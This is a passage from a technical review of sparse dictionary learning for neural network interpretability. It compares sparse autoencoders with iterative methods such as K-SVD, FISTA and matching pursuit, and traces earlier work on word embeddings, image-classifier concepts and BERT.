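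Bricken and colleagues combined parts from several rows of this table, with an L1 penalty that was already 27 years old. They described the sparse autoencoder as a "weak dictionary learning algorithm" and a simpler approximation of the classical ones, and didn't claim to have invented the method. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise says that the idea of learning to predict a code has "a long history in sparse coding".

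### What separate encoder weights can repair

In the example, separate encoder weights remove both false activations on (1.2, 1.6). Suppose the unit for (1, 0) has encoder weights (1, −0.75). Their dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (0.6, 0.8) is 0, so the unit responds to its own atom but not to the third. Weights of (−1.33, 1) do the same for (0, 1). This works without a bias, so no activation has to shrink.

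No weights can do this for the atom (0.6, 0.8). Its unit should output zero for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the weighted sum plus the bias must be zero or less at both points. Because this expression is linear, it is also zero or less everywhere on the line between them. But that line passes through (0.43, 0.57), which is 0.71 times the third atom, where the unit should output 0.71.

The difficulty is that activations vary in strength. If every active atom had a weight of exactly 1, encoder weights of (2.5, 2.5) and a bias of −2.5 would give the correct outputs of 0, 0 and 1. But when strengths vary, a threshold can separate the third atom from the other two only if the strongest activation is less than 1.4 times the weakest, even if only one atom is active at a time. With tied weights the limit is 1.25, so separate weights help but don't remove the problem.

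Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Olshausen, proved a general result of this kind in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). In their model, each atom is either on or off, and the data contain random noise. If an atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, then no function of a single weighted sum of the input gives, for every input, the exact probability that the atom is on.

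Their explanation is that the evidence for one atom depends on whether another atom already accounts for it. Wet grass suggests that a sprinkler has been running, but less strongly if a wet roof shows that it rained. Iterative inference handles this through the overlap term already in Olshausen and Field's equation. The result covers ReLU encoders and several later variants, but not TopK, where each atom's activity depends on the scores of all the others.

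The proof rules out exact inference, but a one-pass encoder might still come close. Researchers call the shortfall between its codes and the optimal ones the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation vector. Experiments are needed to show how much the gap matters in practice.

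### Anthropic's reasons for the weaker method

Bricken and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, knew that they were choosing a weaker algorithm. They had tried several classical methods and reported that standard dictionary learning had "significant issues with overfitting". They preferred the autoencoder because it scales to very large datasets, which they considered necessary for finding the features of a model trained on a large and varied body of text. They trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors. They were also concerned that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot access, since a network doesn't solve the NP-hard problem of exact sparse recovery. An autoencoder's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so they expected it to separate features about as well as the network can.

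### Can the classical methods scale?

In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) adapted K-SVD to the activations of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google language model with about two billion parameters. They computed the overlaps between all pairs of atoms in advance, so each step of matching pursuit needed little more than a lookup and an addition. They also updated many atoms in parallel and used a new batch of 65,536 vectors in each round. On 2.6 million activation vectors, with 4,096 atoms and 20 active per vector, the algorithm took about 8 minutes on one cloud machine without a GPU. They estimated that ordinary K-SVD would have taken more than 30 days.

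Valentin and colleagues tested the resulting dictionary on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. K-SVD beat the basic ReLU autoencoder on all of them except automated interpretability, which scores how well a language model can describe the atoms, and one case of predicting labels from a few atoms. It scored about the same as newer autoencoders, again except on automated interpretability. Valentin and colleagues take the similar scores of two such different methods as a sign that autoencoders already find strong solutions.

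This answers only part of the scaling argument. Bricken and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much data, and Valentin and colleagues say it isn't clear whether millions of vectors are enough. Valentin and colleagues' training measures stopped improving after about 1.3 million vectors, which suggests that more data would not have helped a dictionary of 4,096 atoms. However, they cite a theoretical lower bound, for one simple statistical model, on which the number of vectors needed grows with the square of the number of atoms. If the real requirement followed that bound, Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary, with 131,072 atoms, would need about 1,000 times as many vectors as one with 4,096.

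*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* skips the dictionary update step. It runs matching pursuit on activation vectors and adds a vector to the dictionary if the existing atoms reconstruct it too poorly. This takes about 1% of the time needed to train a sparse autoencoder, and the paper applies the method to Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Matching pursuit can therefore run on very large models, though its speed is not evidence that the atoms are good.

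Training an encoder that runs matching pursuit is much slower than training an ordinary one, because each step takes as much computation as a complete pass of an ordinary encoder. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained such encoders, with about 32,000 atoms, on 300 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. Each took around 24 hours on a GPU, compared with about 2 hours for an ordinary autoencoder, and training could take more than 100 hours without a limit on the number of steps. A variant with a fixed 85 steps per token trained more than three times as fast as the others.

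A slower method might still be practical if it needs less data. Vafaii and colleagues' BeFOND has no encoder and runs ten rounds of inference per vector at evaluation. Trained on about 6 million tokens, a BeFOND dictionary of 524,288 atoms for Gemma-2-2B matched one of Google's published autoencoders, trained on 8 billion, at predicting labels from a single atom. Part of the need for billions of examples may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than from the task. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that BeFOND uses more computation per token. They also ran the comparison themselves, and it is too recent for others to have repeated.

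### Are iterative methods too strong?

Theoretical work supports Bricken and colleagues' worry. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features, of which 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, an iterative method could recover the active ones from a vector of about 920 dimensions. A linear readout, which computes each feature's value as a weighted sum of the vector's entries, would need about 20,000. Many transformers use vectors of a few thousand dimensions, which could therefore contain features that a good algorithm can extract but a single linear step can't.

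Whether the rest of the network could extract these features depends on its depth. A run of ISTA resembles a deep network, so a transformer with dozens of layers might do something similar over several of them. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, which had little more than a linear map between the neurons they decomposed and its predictions. The worry that the network could not extract the features was therefore well founded for that model, but it is weaker for the models people study now.

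One can test the worry by changing the features that an iterative method finds. If the network can't access them, changing them should have little controlled effect on its behaviour. Vafaii and colleagues used RAVEL, a test that tries to change one attribute of something the model represents, such as the country a city is in, while leaving its other attributes alone. They compared BeFOND with several one-pass autoencoders trained on the same amount of data, all with 524,288 atoms:

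| Method | Inference | RAVEL score | Accuracy of predicting labels from one atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | Iterative | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| Best one-pass autoencoder on each measure | One pass | 0.748 | 0.774 |
| Simpler iterative baseline | Iterative | 0.685 | 0.751 |

BeFOND's atoms gave better control over the model than the autoencoders' atoms, the opposite of what one would expect if BeFOND were recovering inaccessible features. But the simpler iterative method did worst on both measures, so iteration alone doesn't explain the result. BeFOND also updates its atoms differently, in a way designed to help it learn rare features.

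Chanin's results are less favourable to iterative methods. His matching pursuit encoders reconstructed activations better than ordinary autoencoders with the same number of active atoms, but they were worse at predicting labels from a few atoms. They also showed more feature absorption, in which an atom for a general property fails to activate in some cases because a more specific atom represents that property instead. He suspects that the more flexible encoder finds degenerate ways of improving reconstruction, and he describes the comparison as "not a rigorous analysis". A "too strong" method might produce roughly this result, with better reconstruction but no more useful atoms, although absorption explains it equally well.

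The gains can also be small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned 16,384 atoms for Gemma-2-2B with FISTA and used the codes to classify texts in eight datasets. The average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for a classifier trained directly on the activations.

### Better inference and better atoms

Better inference helps little when the dictionary is wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed this with artificial data whose true atoms they knew. FISTA with the true atoms classified new combinations of features with about 97% accuracy, for up to 10,000 features. But when they kept a sparse autoencoder's learned atoms and replaced its encoder with FISTA, they saw no meaningful improvement, because many of those atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Learning the dictionary with FISTA also worked poorly at larger sizes. The codes correlated almost perfectly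 with the true features when there were 100 features and enough data, but the correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features.

Vafaii and colleagues agree that the dictionary matters, but argue that inference affects how it develops. When they removed the overlap term from BeFOND during training, it recovered the true atoms less well as the atoms overlapped more. This is compatible with the failure of the replacement encoder, because the old encoder had already shaped the atoms before the swap.

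Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar effect on images of handwritten digits. One-pass autoencoders learned atoms that were closer to perpendicular, which makes ignoring their overlap less harmful. An encoder based on matching pursuit learned atoms that overlapped more, but it chose relatively dissimilar ones for each image. The encoder therefore influences which atoms a researcher finds, even with the same objective and data.

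Known guarantees don't settle the choice, since they cover few of the cases that matter. Valentin and colleagues cite a classical condition under which matching pursuit (in a refined form) and L1 methods are certain to recover a code with k active atoms:

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms of length 1. In the three-atom example μ is 0.8, so the guarantee covers one active atom. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and 16,384 atoms in that space can't all have dot products below about 0.019. Even the best possible dictionary of that size would guarantee recovery of at most 26 active atoms. Chanin's encoders used around 85 or 265 atoms per token. Recovery often succeeds beyond a worst-case limit, but nobody has proved that it does for these models.

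Tang and colleagues studied the autoencoders themselves, in the extreme case where features are almost never active. They proved that the reconstruction error then comes close to its minimum exactly when the autoencoder reproduces each feature perfectly whenever that feature occurs alone. An autoencoder can meet this condition without finding the right atoms. In the three-atom example, one that uses only (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduces the third feature perfectly, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, but has no unit for it. The sparsity penalty is needed to rule out that solution. They also proved that training can get stuck at a poor solution in which one unit responds to several features while other units never respond. They suggest this is why resampling dead units helps.

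## Word embeddings as sparse sums of meanings

During the 2010s, researchers in natural language processing applied sparse dictionary learning to word embeddings. These vectors reflect what a trained system has learned about language, so this work is closer to decomposing a network's activations than the work on photographs was.

An embedding method gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, often of 300 numbers. It relies on the linguist J. R. Firth's (1957) idea that the words around a word reveal its meaning. GloVe, a popular method, fits its vectors to counts of how often pairs of words occur near each other in billions of words of text. The skip-gram version of word2vec trains its vectors to predict the words within a few places of each word. With either method, words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Some relations between words also appear as directions,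 so the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

The individual coordinates, however, are not interpretable. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) took the coordinates on which a word has its largest values and listed the other words with large values there. For "mathematics", one GloVe coordinate gave "intelligence, government, foreign, security" and another gave "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses". GloVe and word2vec are trained on dot products between vectors, and rotating the whole space leaves these unchanged. The training objective therefore does not favor aligning meanings with coordinates, much as in the residual stream of a transformer.

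### Ten times as many atoms as dimensions

In 2012 Murphy and colleagues built sparse, non-negative word vectors directly from co-occurrence counts. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished embeddings instead, so their method works whatever program produced the vectors. They wanted something closer to linguists' theories of word meaning, which sort words into discrete classes. For each word they minimised

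‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ| + τ‖D‖²

over both the atoms and the codes. The first two terms are Olshausen and Field's cost with the absolute-value penalty, and the third keeps the atoms from growing. Faruqui and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the word "overcomplete".

They ran the method on four published sets of embeddings. They used 3,000 atoms each for GloVe and skip-gram, which had 300 dimensions, 500 for a set with 50 dimensions, and 960 for one with 48. For GloVe they also tried dictionaries of between 300 and 6,000 atoms, and average performance on a group of language tasks was highest at 3,000. This was a practical argument for overcompleteness in language data, and it made no claim about how many meanings there are.

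Their codes were less sparse than the percentage of zeros suggests. With GloVe, 91% of the weights were zero, but the other 9% of 3,000 atoms is still about 270 active atoms, nearly as many as the 300 numbers in the original vector. An exact code in 300 dimensions is guaranteed to be the unique sparsest one only if it uses 150 atoms or fewer. Sparsity also varied a lot between words. In the set with 500 atoms, 98% of the weights were zero, so an average word had about 10 active atoms, but three animal words each had at least 102, since they had that many in common.

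Faruqui and colleagues then used the vectors as input for seven tasks, such as judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Averaged over the tasks and the four sets of embeddings, the sparse vectors beat the originals by 4.2 points out of 100. Another version, with non-negative weights and every non-zero weight replaced by 1, beat them by 4.8 points. For these tasks, the strength of the active atoms hardly mattered. Part of the gain may come from the greater length of the vectors, because a simple classifier can do more with 3,000 inputs than with 300.

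### The word-intrusion test

To measure readability, Faruqui and colleagues used the word-intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues devised in 2009 for topic models, programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. A person sees five words and has to pick out the intruder. The other four are the top-ranked words on one coordinate, while the intruder ranks in the bottom half on that coordinate but in the top 10% on some other. In one of the questions, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". If the four words have nothing in common, the person can only guess and will be right about 20% of the time.

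They took the 25 highest-variance coordinates from each set of embeddings, before and after the transformation, and gave each question to three judges. The judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% of the time with the sparse ones. The paper's text describes this as a rise in agreement between the judges, but its table lists these figures as accuracy and shows agreement rising from 70% to 77%.

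Later interpretability researchers also relied on people to score atoms. The intrusion test has an advantage over asking someone whether a list of words makes sense, because it has a right answer. But it uses only the words with the highest values on a coordinate, so an atom can pass even if its weaker activations make no sense.

### Why the senses of a word add up

Faruqui and colleagues showed that sparse coding of word vectors was useful, but not why a word vector should be a sum of meanings in the first place. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, gave an explanation for words with several senses. (This is Sanjeev Arora, not the Arora of the 2026 experiment on neurons and verb agreement. The paper appeared in the *Transactions of the ACL* in 2018.)

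The word "tie" can refer to an article of clothing, a drawn match or an act of fastening. Suppose someone went through the whole body of text, labelled each occurrence with its sense, and trained a separate vector for each label. Arora and colleagues claim that the ordinary vector for "tie" is close to a weighted sum of these:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie₁) + α₂ v(tie₂) + α₃ v(tie₃) + …

where no weight is negative. They call this the Linearity Assertion. It is surprising because embedding methods are highly nonlinear.

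Their argument starts from a simplified model of how text comes about. At each point in a text there is a vector c, the discourse, which stands for what the text is about at that point. In the model, c comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and each of the n words in a short window is then drawn independently with probability

Pr[w | c] = exp(c · v(w)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A word is therefore likely when its vector points in nearly the same direction as the discourse. The derivation also needs an assumption about how Z depends on c, which holds roughly when word vectors are spread fairly evenly over all directions.

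One can now estimate c in two ways. Given only that a word w occurred, the expected discourse is

E[c | w] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v(w)

and given all the words in the window it is

E[c | w₁, …, wₙ] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v(w₁) + … + v(wₙ)).

If one averages the estimate from the whole window over all the windows that contain w, the result must equal the estimate from w alone. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

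v(w) ≈ A × (average, over windows containing w, of the mean word vector in the window)

where the matrix A is the same for every word. In other words, a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average of its surroundings.

The Linearity Assertion follows almost immediately from the theorem. If "tie" means clothing in 600 of its 1,000 occurrences and a drawn match in the other 400, the average over all its windows is 0.6 times the clothing average plus 0.4 times the match average. A linear function preserves weighted sums, so the vector for "tie" is about 0.6 times the clothing vector plus 0.4 times the match vector. The theorem implies that a sense making up 2% of occurrences gets a weight of only 0.02, which would be hard to tell from noise.

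Arora and colleagues tested the steps separately. To test the linear function A, they averaged the vectors of the words surrounding each word in Wikipedia, fitted A on two thirds of the words and used it to predict the vectors of the rest. The cosine between the predicted and actual GloVe vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) averaged between 0.94 and 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without A.

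They tested the assertion with artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words and replaced every occurrence of either word with a single made-up word, so the vectors of the two original words are the true sense vectors. When they merged 10 pairs, the trained vector of the made-up word had a cosine of about 0.9 with the weighted sum that the theorem gives. When they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the cosine was still above 0.7. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the true sense vectors are known, although randomly paired words are less related than the senses of a real word often are.

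"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" also tests real words, building a rough vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a dictionary database. The cosine between a word's vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors averaged between 0.72 and 0.76. A random vector in 300 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.1 with the space spanned by three others. A perfect match would be unlikely because the definitions are short.

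### Atoms of discourse

The vector for "tie" is a sum of sense vectors, but a vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the sense vectors cannot be recovered from it alone. Arora and colleagues therefore considered all the words together. A discourse about clothing makes "shoe", "jacket" and the clothing sense of "tie" likely, so the discourse's vector has a large dot product with the vectors for all three and can stand in for the unknown sense vector. They looked for a limited set of vectors from which every word vector in the vocabulary could be built, using at most five for each word. They note that this is sparse coding and cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper.

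They solved the problem with K-SVD, on 300-dimensional vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and found that about 2,000 atoms worked best. They chose this number by running the algorithm several times from different random starting points. A large fraction of the atoms from one run closely matched atoms from another, and merging the runs without duplicates gave a dictionary of about the same size. They removed about 100 atoms that looked meaningless and called the rest atoms of discourse. Allowing more than five atoms per word mostly added small weights that they could not distinguish from noise.

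The nearest words to each atom show what it represents:

| Atoms for "tie" | Atoms for "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The algorithm received only one vector per word and no information about senses, but it still separated "spring" the season from the coiled metal part and the stream. It used five atoms for every word, however many senses the word had, so the last one or two were often mistakes, such as opera for "tie".

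Arora and colleagues tested whether the atoms help to tell a word's senses apart in context. They estimated the probability that a given atom is the intended sense from how strongly the word uses the atom and how well the atom matches the surrounding text. In one standard test, a program gets an ambiguous word and about 40 pieces of text and has to group the texts by sense. One of the test's two scores tends to favour few groups and the other many. With both two and five groups, their method did better than a 2017 method by Mu and colleagues on the first score and worse on the second.

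They also designed a test called the police lineup. A program gets an ambiguous word and 20 possible senses, each described by eight related words, and has to pick out the word's true senses. When their method chose four senses, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students at American universities who were not native English speakers did about as well. Because 2,000 atoms are too few to cover all the senses in a dictionary, the method's score used the word's own vector as well as the atoms.

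The paper's abstract states that "multiple word senses reside in linear superposition within the word embedding". The wording resembles that of the later superposition hypothesis, but here the sum comes from averaging over a word's occurrences rather than from having fewer neurons than features.

### An autoencoder on word vectors

SPINE used the method that interpretability researchers later adopted. Subramanian and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on the 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors of 15,000 common words. Its encoder and decoder are

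z = f(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_o z + b_o

The function f is a ReLU capped at 1. During training they added random noise to the input. Apart from the noise, the cap and the form of the sparsity penalty, this is essentially the network that Bricken and colleagues trained on a language model six years later.

The penalty has two parts. The first, adapted from Ng's lecture notes, applies when a unit's average activity over all the words is above a target of 0.15. A unit could meet that target by being weakly active for every word, which would not be sparse, so the second part adds z(1 − z) for each activation z. This term is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, which pushes units to be fully on or off. The target still allows the equivalent of 150 fully active units per word, compared with the five atoms of Arora and colleagues.

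Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, but they had to make it very strong to get units as coherent as those from their own penalty, and reconstruction suffered. For the same reconstruction error, their own penalty gave more coherent units according to an automatic measure, so they dropped L1.

The units separated the senses of a word, as the atoms of discourse had. For "remote", the word2vec version had one unit for "villages, hamlet, villagers", one for "mountainous, hilly, impoverished" and one for "button, buttons, click".

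For the intrusion test, Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 of the 1,000 units at random and had three paid workers answer each question, taking the majority answer. They did the same for the original embeddings and for Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, later ran a similar test on fastText embeddings, so three studies have now measured the sparse coding method:

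| Study | Embeddings | Original coordinates | Sparse coding, 2015 method | The study's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Four sets | 57% | 71% | (same method) |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| Templeton | fastText | 31% | 77% | 80% |

Scores for the 2015 sparse coding method range from 28% to 77%, so percentages can't be compared across studies. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the coordinates with the highest variance, which may be easier to interpret than a random sample. Subramanian and colleagues gave sparse coding 1,000 atoms to match SPINE, their own method, although its inventors had chosen 3,000 for vectors of this length. When Templeton used 3,000 atoms and tested random coordinates, sparse coding did nearly as well as Templeton's own method. SPINE's large lead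 over sparse coding may therefore be partly due to the smaller number of atoms. Its lead over the original coordinates is much more certain, since these did little better than chance in both later studies.

Templeton's method replaces the learned dictionary with 3,000 ordinary word vectors, plus 11 vectors for grammatical properties, so every atom has a name. The code for "carbon", for example, includes 0.79 of "nitrogen", 0.3 of "fossil" and 0.13 of "wood". When people saw the atom's name as a hint, they found the intruder 84% of the time.

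Templeton also tested vectors rebuilt from the sparse codes on a set of word analogies. Accuracy was 33% with about 20 active atoms per word and 83% with about 127, compared with 88% for the original vectors. Templeton warned that sparse coding can give very different codes to similar vectors.

Subramanian and colleagues' more interpretable vectors beat the original GloVe vectors on six of seven language tasks, but beat the original word2vec vectors on only three. With 2,000 or more units, the units became easier to interpret, but the vectors did much worse on the tasks.

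### Splitting "apple"

In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zhang, Chen and two colleagues returned to sparse coding with iterative inference. One of the colleagues was Bruno Olshausen, who had published his paper on natural images 23 years earlier. They learned 1,000 atoms for 300-dimensional word vectors, using FISTA to find the codes with an L1 penalty and nonnegative weights. They didn't fix the number of active atoms or make the weights binary, because a word may have any number of aspects in different strengths.

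They named each atom after the words that use it most. An atom whose top words included "hospital", "physician" and "nurse" became "medical", and one with "strongest", "funniest" and "largest" became "superlative". Somewhat less than 10% of the atoms had no meaning they could identify. Some of these were weakly active for more than a tenth of the vocabulary, while others seemed to group words by how common they are.

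A well-known example of a word embedding written as a sparse sum of meanings is "apple". *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists its weights as 0.22 for the "mobile&IT" atom, 0.16 for "fruit", 0.11 for "organism" and 0.09 for "dessert", with the remaining 0.42 on other atoms.

The largest named part is the technology company, which is plausible for text from the web. "Dessert", "organism" and "fruit" are aspects of a single dictionary sense, so the code describes a word more finely than a list of its senses would. The weights add up to 1, and the four named parts make up only 58% of that total.

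Some of the odder atoms reflected the training text. The code for "so" contained an atom for German words, probably because the text included some German, where "so" is also a word. "King" had a "bedding" atom in GloVe vectors trained on web pages but not in vectors trained on Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues checked the Wikipedia text and found that "king" occurred with the top words of the "royal" atom more than 30 times as often as with those of the "bedding" atom. Arora and colleagues' theorem also implies that a sense that is rare in the text has a small weight in the vector.

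Zhang and colleagues also changed word vectors by adding and subtracting atoms. Because the word vectors had an average length of about 7.2 and the atoms a length of 1, they multiplied each atom by 4. Adding "female" to "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", adding "vehicle" to "hospital" gave "ambulance", and subtracting "military" from "soldier" gave "man". Interpretability researchers later did something similar when they changed a feature in a language model and watched its output. Zhang and colleagues show eight examples and don't report how often the method fails.

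They had more systematic evidence from word analogies, such as "slow" is to "slower" as "good" is to "better". Several atoms often had nearly the same meaning, so they first grouped atoms that tend to be active on the same words. They then accepted an answer only if the relevant group was more active on it than on words from the other side of the relation. This raised overall accuracy by 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points for each of the four embedding methods they tried. The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary vector arithmetic, which has no group of atoms matched to the relation.

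### What one vector per word leaves out

By 2019, published work on word vectors had already described features as directions that add up, used overcomplete dictionaries, and separated the meanings of ambiguous words with a sparse code. It had also tested readability with human judges and used a sparse autoencoder. These ideas were therefore not new when later papers applied them to language models, though the papers' claims about language models may have been.

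A word embedding is the same in every sentence, so the weight of "fruit" in the code for "apple" reflects how the word is used across billions of words of text, and it doesn't change when the topic is a telephone. A sparse code for the embedding can therefore list a word's senses but can't select the one that applies, so Arora and colleagues had to add a calculation with the surrounding text. A good code for an activation vector should contain the fruit feature only when the text is about fruit, along with features of the sentence that no single word has.

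The size of the vocabulary also limits the amount of training data. Subramanian and colleagues trained 1,000 units on 15,000 vectors, while Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion activation vectors. Subramanian and colleagues note that a dictionary with as many atoms as there are words could give each word its own atom. Such a code would be readable but useless, because it would not capture anything that words share. A language model produces new activation vectors for any new text, so a much larger dictionary can still be informative.

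A finished set of word embeddings is a lookup table and doesn't compute anything. Its atoms describe how words occur together in the training text, and researchers had to add classifiers or search for nearest words to see the atoms' effects. Nobody could use them to explain how a network gets from its input to its output, or remove one and see which prediction changes. The atoms come closest to explaining a transformer at its input, where each token also starts as one fixed vector.

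Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their vectors do not depend on context, and suggested applying dictionary learning to attention-based models next. Two years later Yun and colleagues, again including Chen and Olshausen, applied it to the transformer BERT.

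## Dictionary learning inside neural networks before 2022

Yun and colleagues' 2021 paper on BERT is the closest predecessor of the sparse autoencoder work on language models. But other researchers had already factored the hidden vectors of trained networks, mostly image models, and had run some checks that Yun and colleagues did not.

### Goh's thought vectors

In 2016 Gabriel Goh published the essay *Decoding the Thought Vector* on his website. "Thought vector" was then a popular name for the hidden vector in which a network summarises a whole sentence or picture. Goh argued that such a vector combines a small number of active attributes, each stored as a direction, and that sparse coding could recover them. He ran K-SVD on the hidden vectors of trained networks, including one that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces.

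Researchers already knew that adding a "smile" direction to a hidden vector could make a generated face smile. They had found such directions by averaging the vectors of pictures that shared an attribute, so they had to choose the attribute first. Dictionary learning needs no labels, and it can find attributes that researchers did not think to look for.

Atoms are easy to check in a network that generates faces, because one can change an atom's weight, run the rest of the network and look at the new picture. Interpretability researchers later made the same kind of intervention in language models. Goh's essay gives examples rather than measurements, so it is a precedent more for the hypothesis and the application than for the demonstration.

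### Concepts in image classifiers

Researchers who wanted to explain image classifiers used a related method, non-negative matrix factorisation. It solves the same equation, x = Dz + error, but requires every entry of D and z to be zero or more. The activations of many image classifiers are already non-negative, because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With no negative terms, atoms can't cancel each other out, so they tend to be parts that add together.

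The method doesn't explicitly reward sparsity. In the earlier example, half the data lie along (1, 0) and half along (0.6, 0.8). The atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) rebuild every point exactly, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the method doesn't favor either pair. A sparsity penalty would favor the first, because it needs only one nonzero weight per point. Vision researchers also usually used only a handful of atoms, far fewer than the number of neurons in the layer, so their dictionaries were undercomplete.

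Three papers used the method in different ways:

- In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and several co-authors factored a layer's activations for a single image, which replaced hundreds of neurons with a few groups that a person could look at together.
- In *Deep Feature Factorization for Concept Discovery* (2018), Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk factored the activations for a set of images together. Each atom then gave a heat map that marked the same kind of object or part in every image.
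- In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2021), Ruihan Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the atoms, passed them through the rest of the classifier and measured how well its predictions survived.

Ruihan Zhang and colleagues checked their dictionary by running the network on the reconstructed activations. This detects when a dictionary has lost information the network uses, which can happen even when the squared error is small. Interpretability researchers now routinely use the same check on sparse autoencoders.

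Few of these authors described their work as dictionary learning. Costa and colleagues credit Fel and colleagues (2023) with formally stating that extracting concepts from a network can be treated as a dictionary learning problem. By then, interpretability researchers had already begun training sparse autoencoders on language models.

### One dictionary for all of BERT

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018. Google trained it mainly to fill in hidden words in a text, using the words on both sides of each gap. Yun and colleagues used the standard 12-layer version, in which each token's activation vector has 768 numbers, and left its weights unchanged.

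Most researchers studying such models at the time used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a known property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. Yun and colleagues objected that a probe can only confirm structure the researcher already has in mind. They also thought that most probing tasks were too simple, and that probes made it hard to locate where in the network a property arises.

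They extended the hypothesis about word embeddings. If the fixed vector for "apple" is a sparse sum of meanings, then the vector for "apple" in a particular sentence, at a particular layer, may be one too. They called the atoms "transformer factors".

They learned a single dictionary for all the layers. Because layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, the output of layer 8 should still contain what layer 2 added, and the same atoms should be useful at both. A shared dictionary also lets researchers follow one atom through the network.

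This argument applies only roughly to BERT, because BERT normalises the vector after every addition. Suppose a vector of length 10 contains a feature with weight 5, and a layer adds another vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The sum has length 14.1. Scaling it back to 10 reduces the feature's weight to 3.5, although no layer has removed anything.

### Training the dictionary

The method alternates between two steps, as Olshausen and Field's did. The first step holds the dictionary fixed and finds the code of each activation vector. Yun and colleagues did this with FISTA, using an L1 penalty λ and non-negative weights. They wrote that FISTA usually converged within 300 steps, but they ran 1,000 to be safe. They tried λ between 0.03 and 3 and chose 0.27. For a unit-length atom that is active on its own, this penalty lowers the weight by 0.27, which is small compared with the weights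 of 5 to 10 that they reported for strongly active atoms.

The second step updates the atoms once, with the codes fixed and no atom allowed to be longer than 1. In this step, Yun and colleagues weighted each vector by 1/√f, where f is the frequency of its word. Without this weighting, the dictionary would mostly learn to represent the few words, such as "the", that make up a large share of the tokens in ordinary text.

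The square root makes sense if the weight multiplies the reconstruction error before squaring, because each vector's squared error is then weighted by 1/f. A word that occurs 60,000 times and a word that occurs 60 times both get a total weight of 1, which matches the stated aim of letting every word in the vocabulary contribute equally. The printed formula instead places the weights between the dictionary and the codes, where the matrix dimensions don't fit. The blogger credwood adapted the published code and, in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, describes it as weighting each token's error by inverse frequency, which agrees with the first reading.

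Training took 200,000 rounds of 200 vectors each, or 40 million vectors in total, and lasted about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. At that speed, the 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues used would have taken about 400 days on the same card. The comparison is rough because the two networks and dictionaries differ, but it illustrates Bricken and colleagues' point that iterative methods scale badly. It also shows that a laboratory with a few hundred cards could have handled the computation.

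Two details of the data matter for interpreting the atoms. According to credwood, the code collected vectors from every other layer, although the paper describes using all of them. The paper's examples fit this, since they all come from even-numbered layers. credwood also points out that the "sentences" were pieces of Wikipedia text cut to a certain length, some of which run across the boundary between two articles. One example moves from a passage on superconductivity to the life of Babe Ruth.

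### How large was the dictionary?

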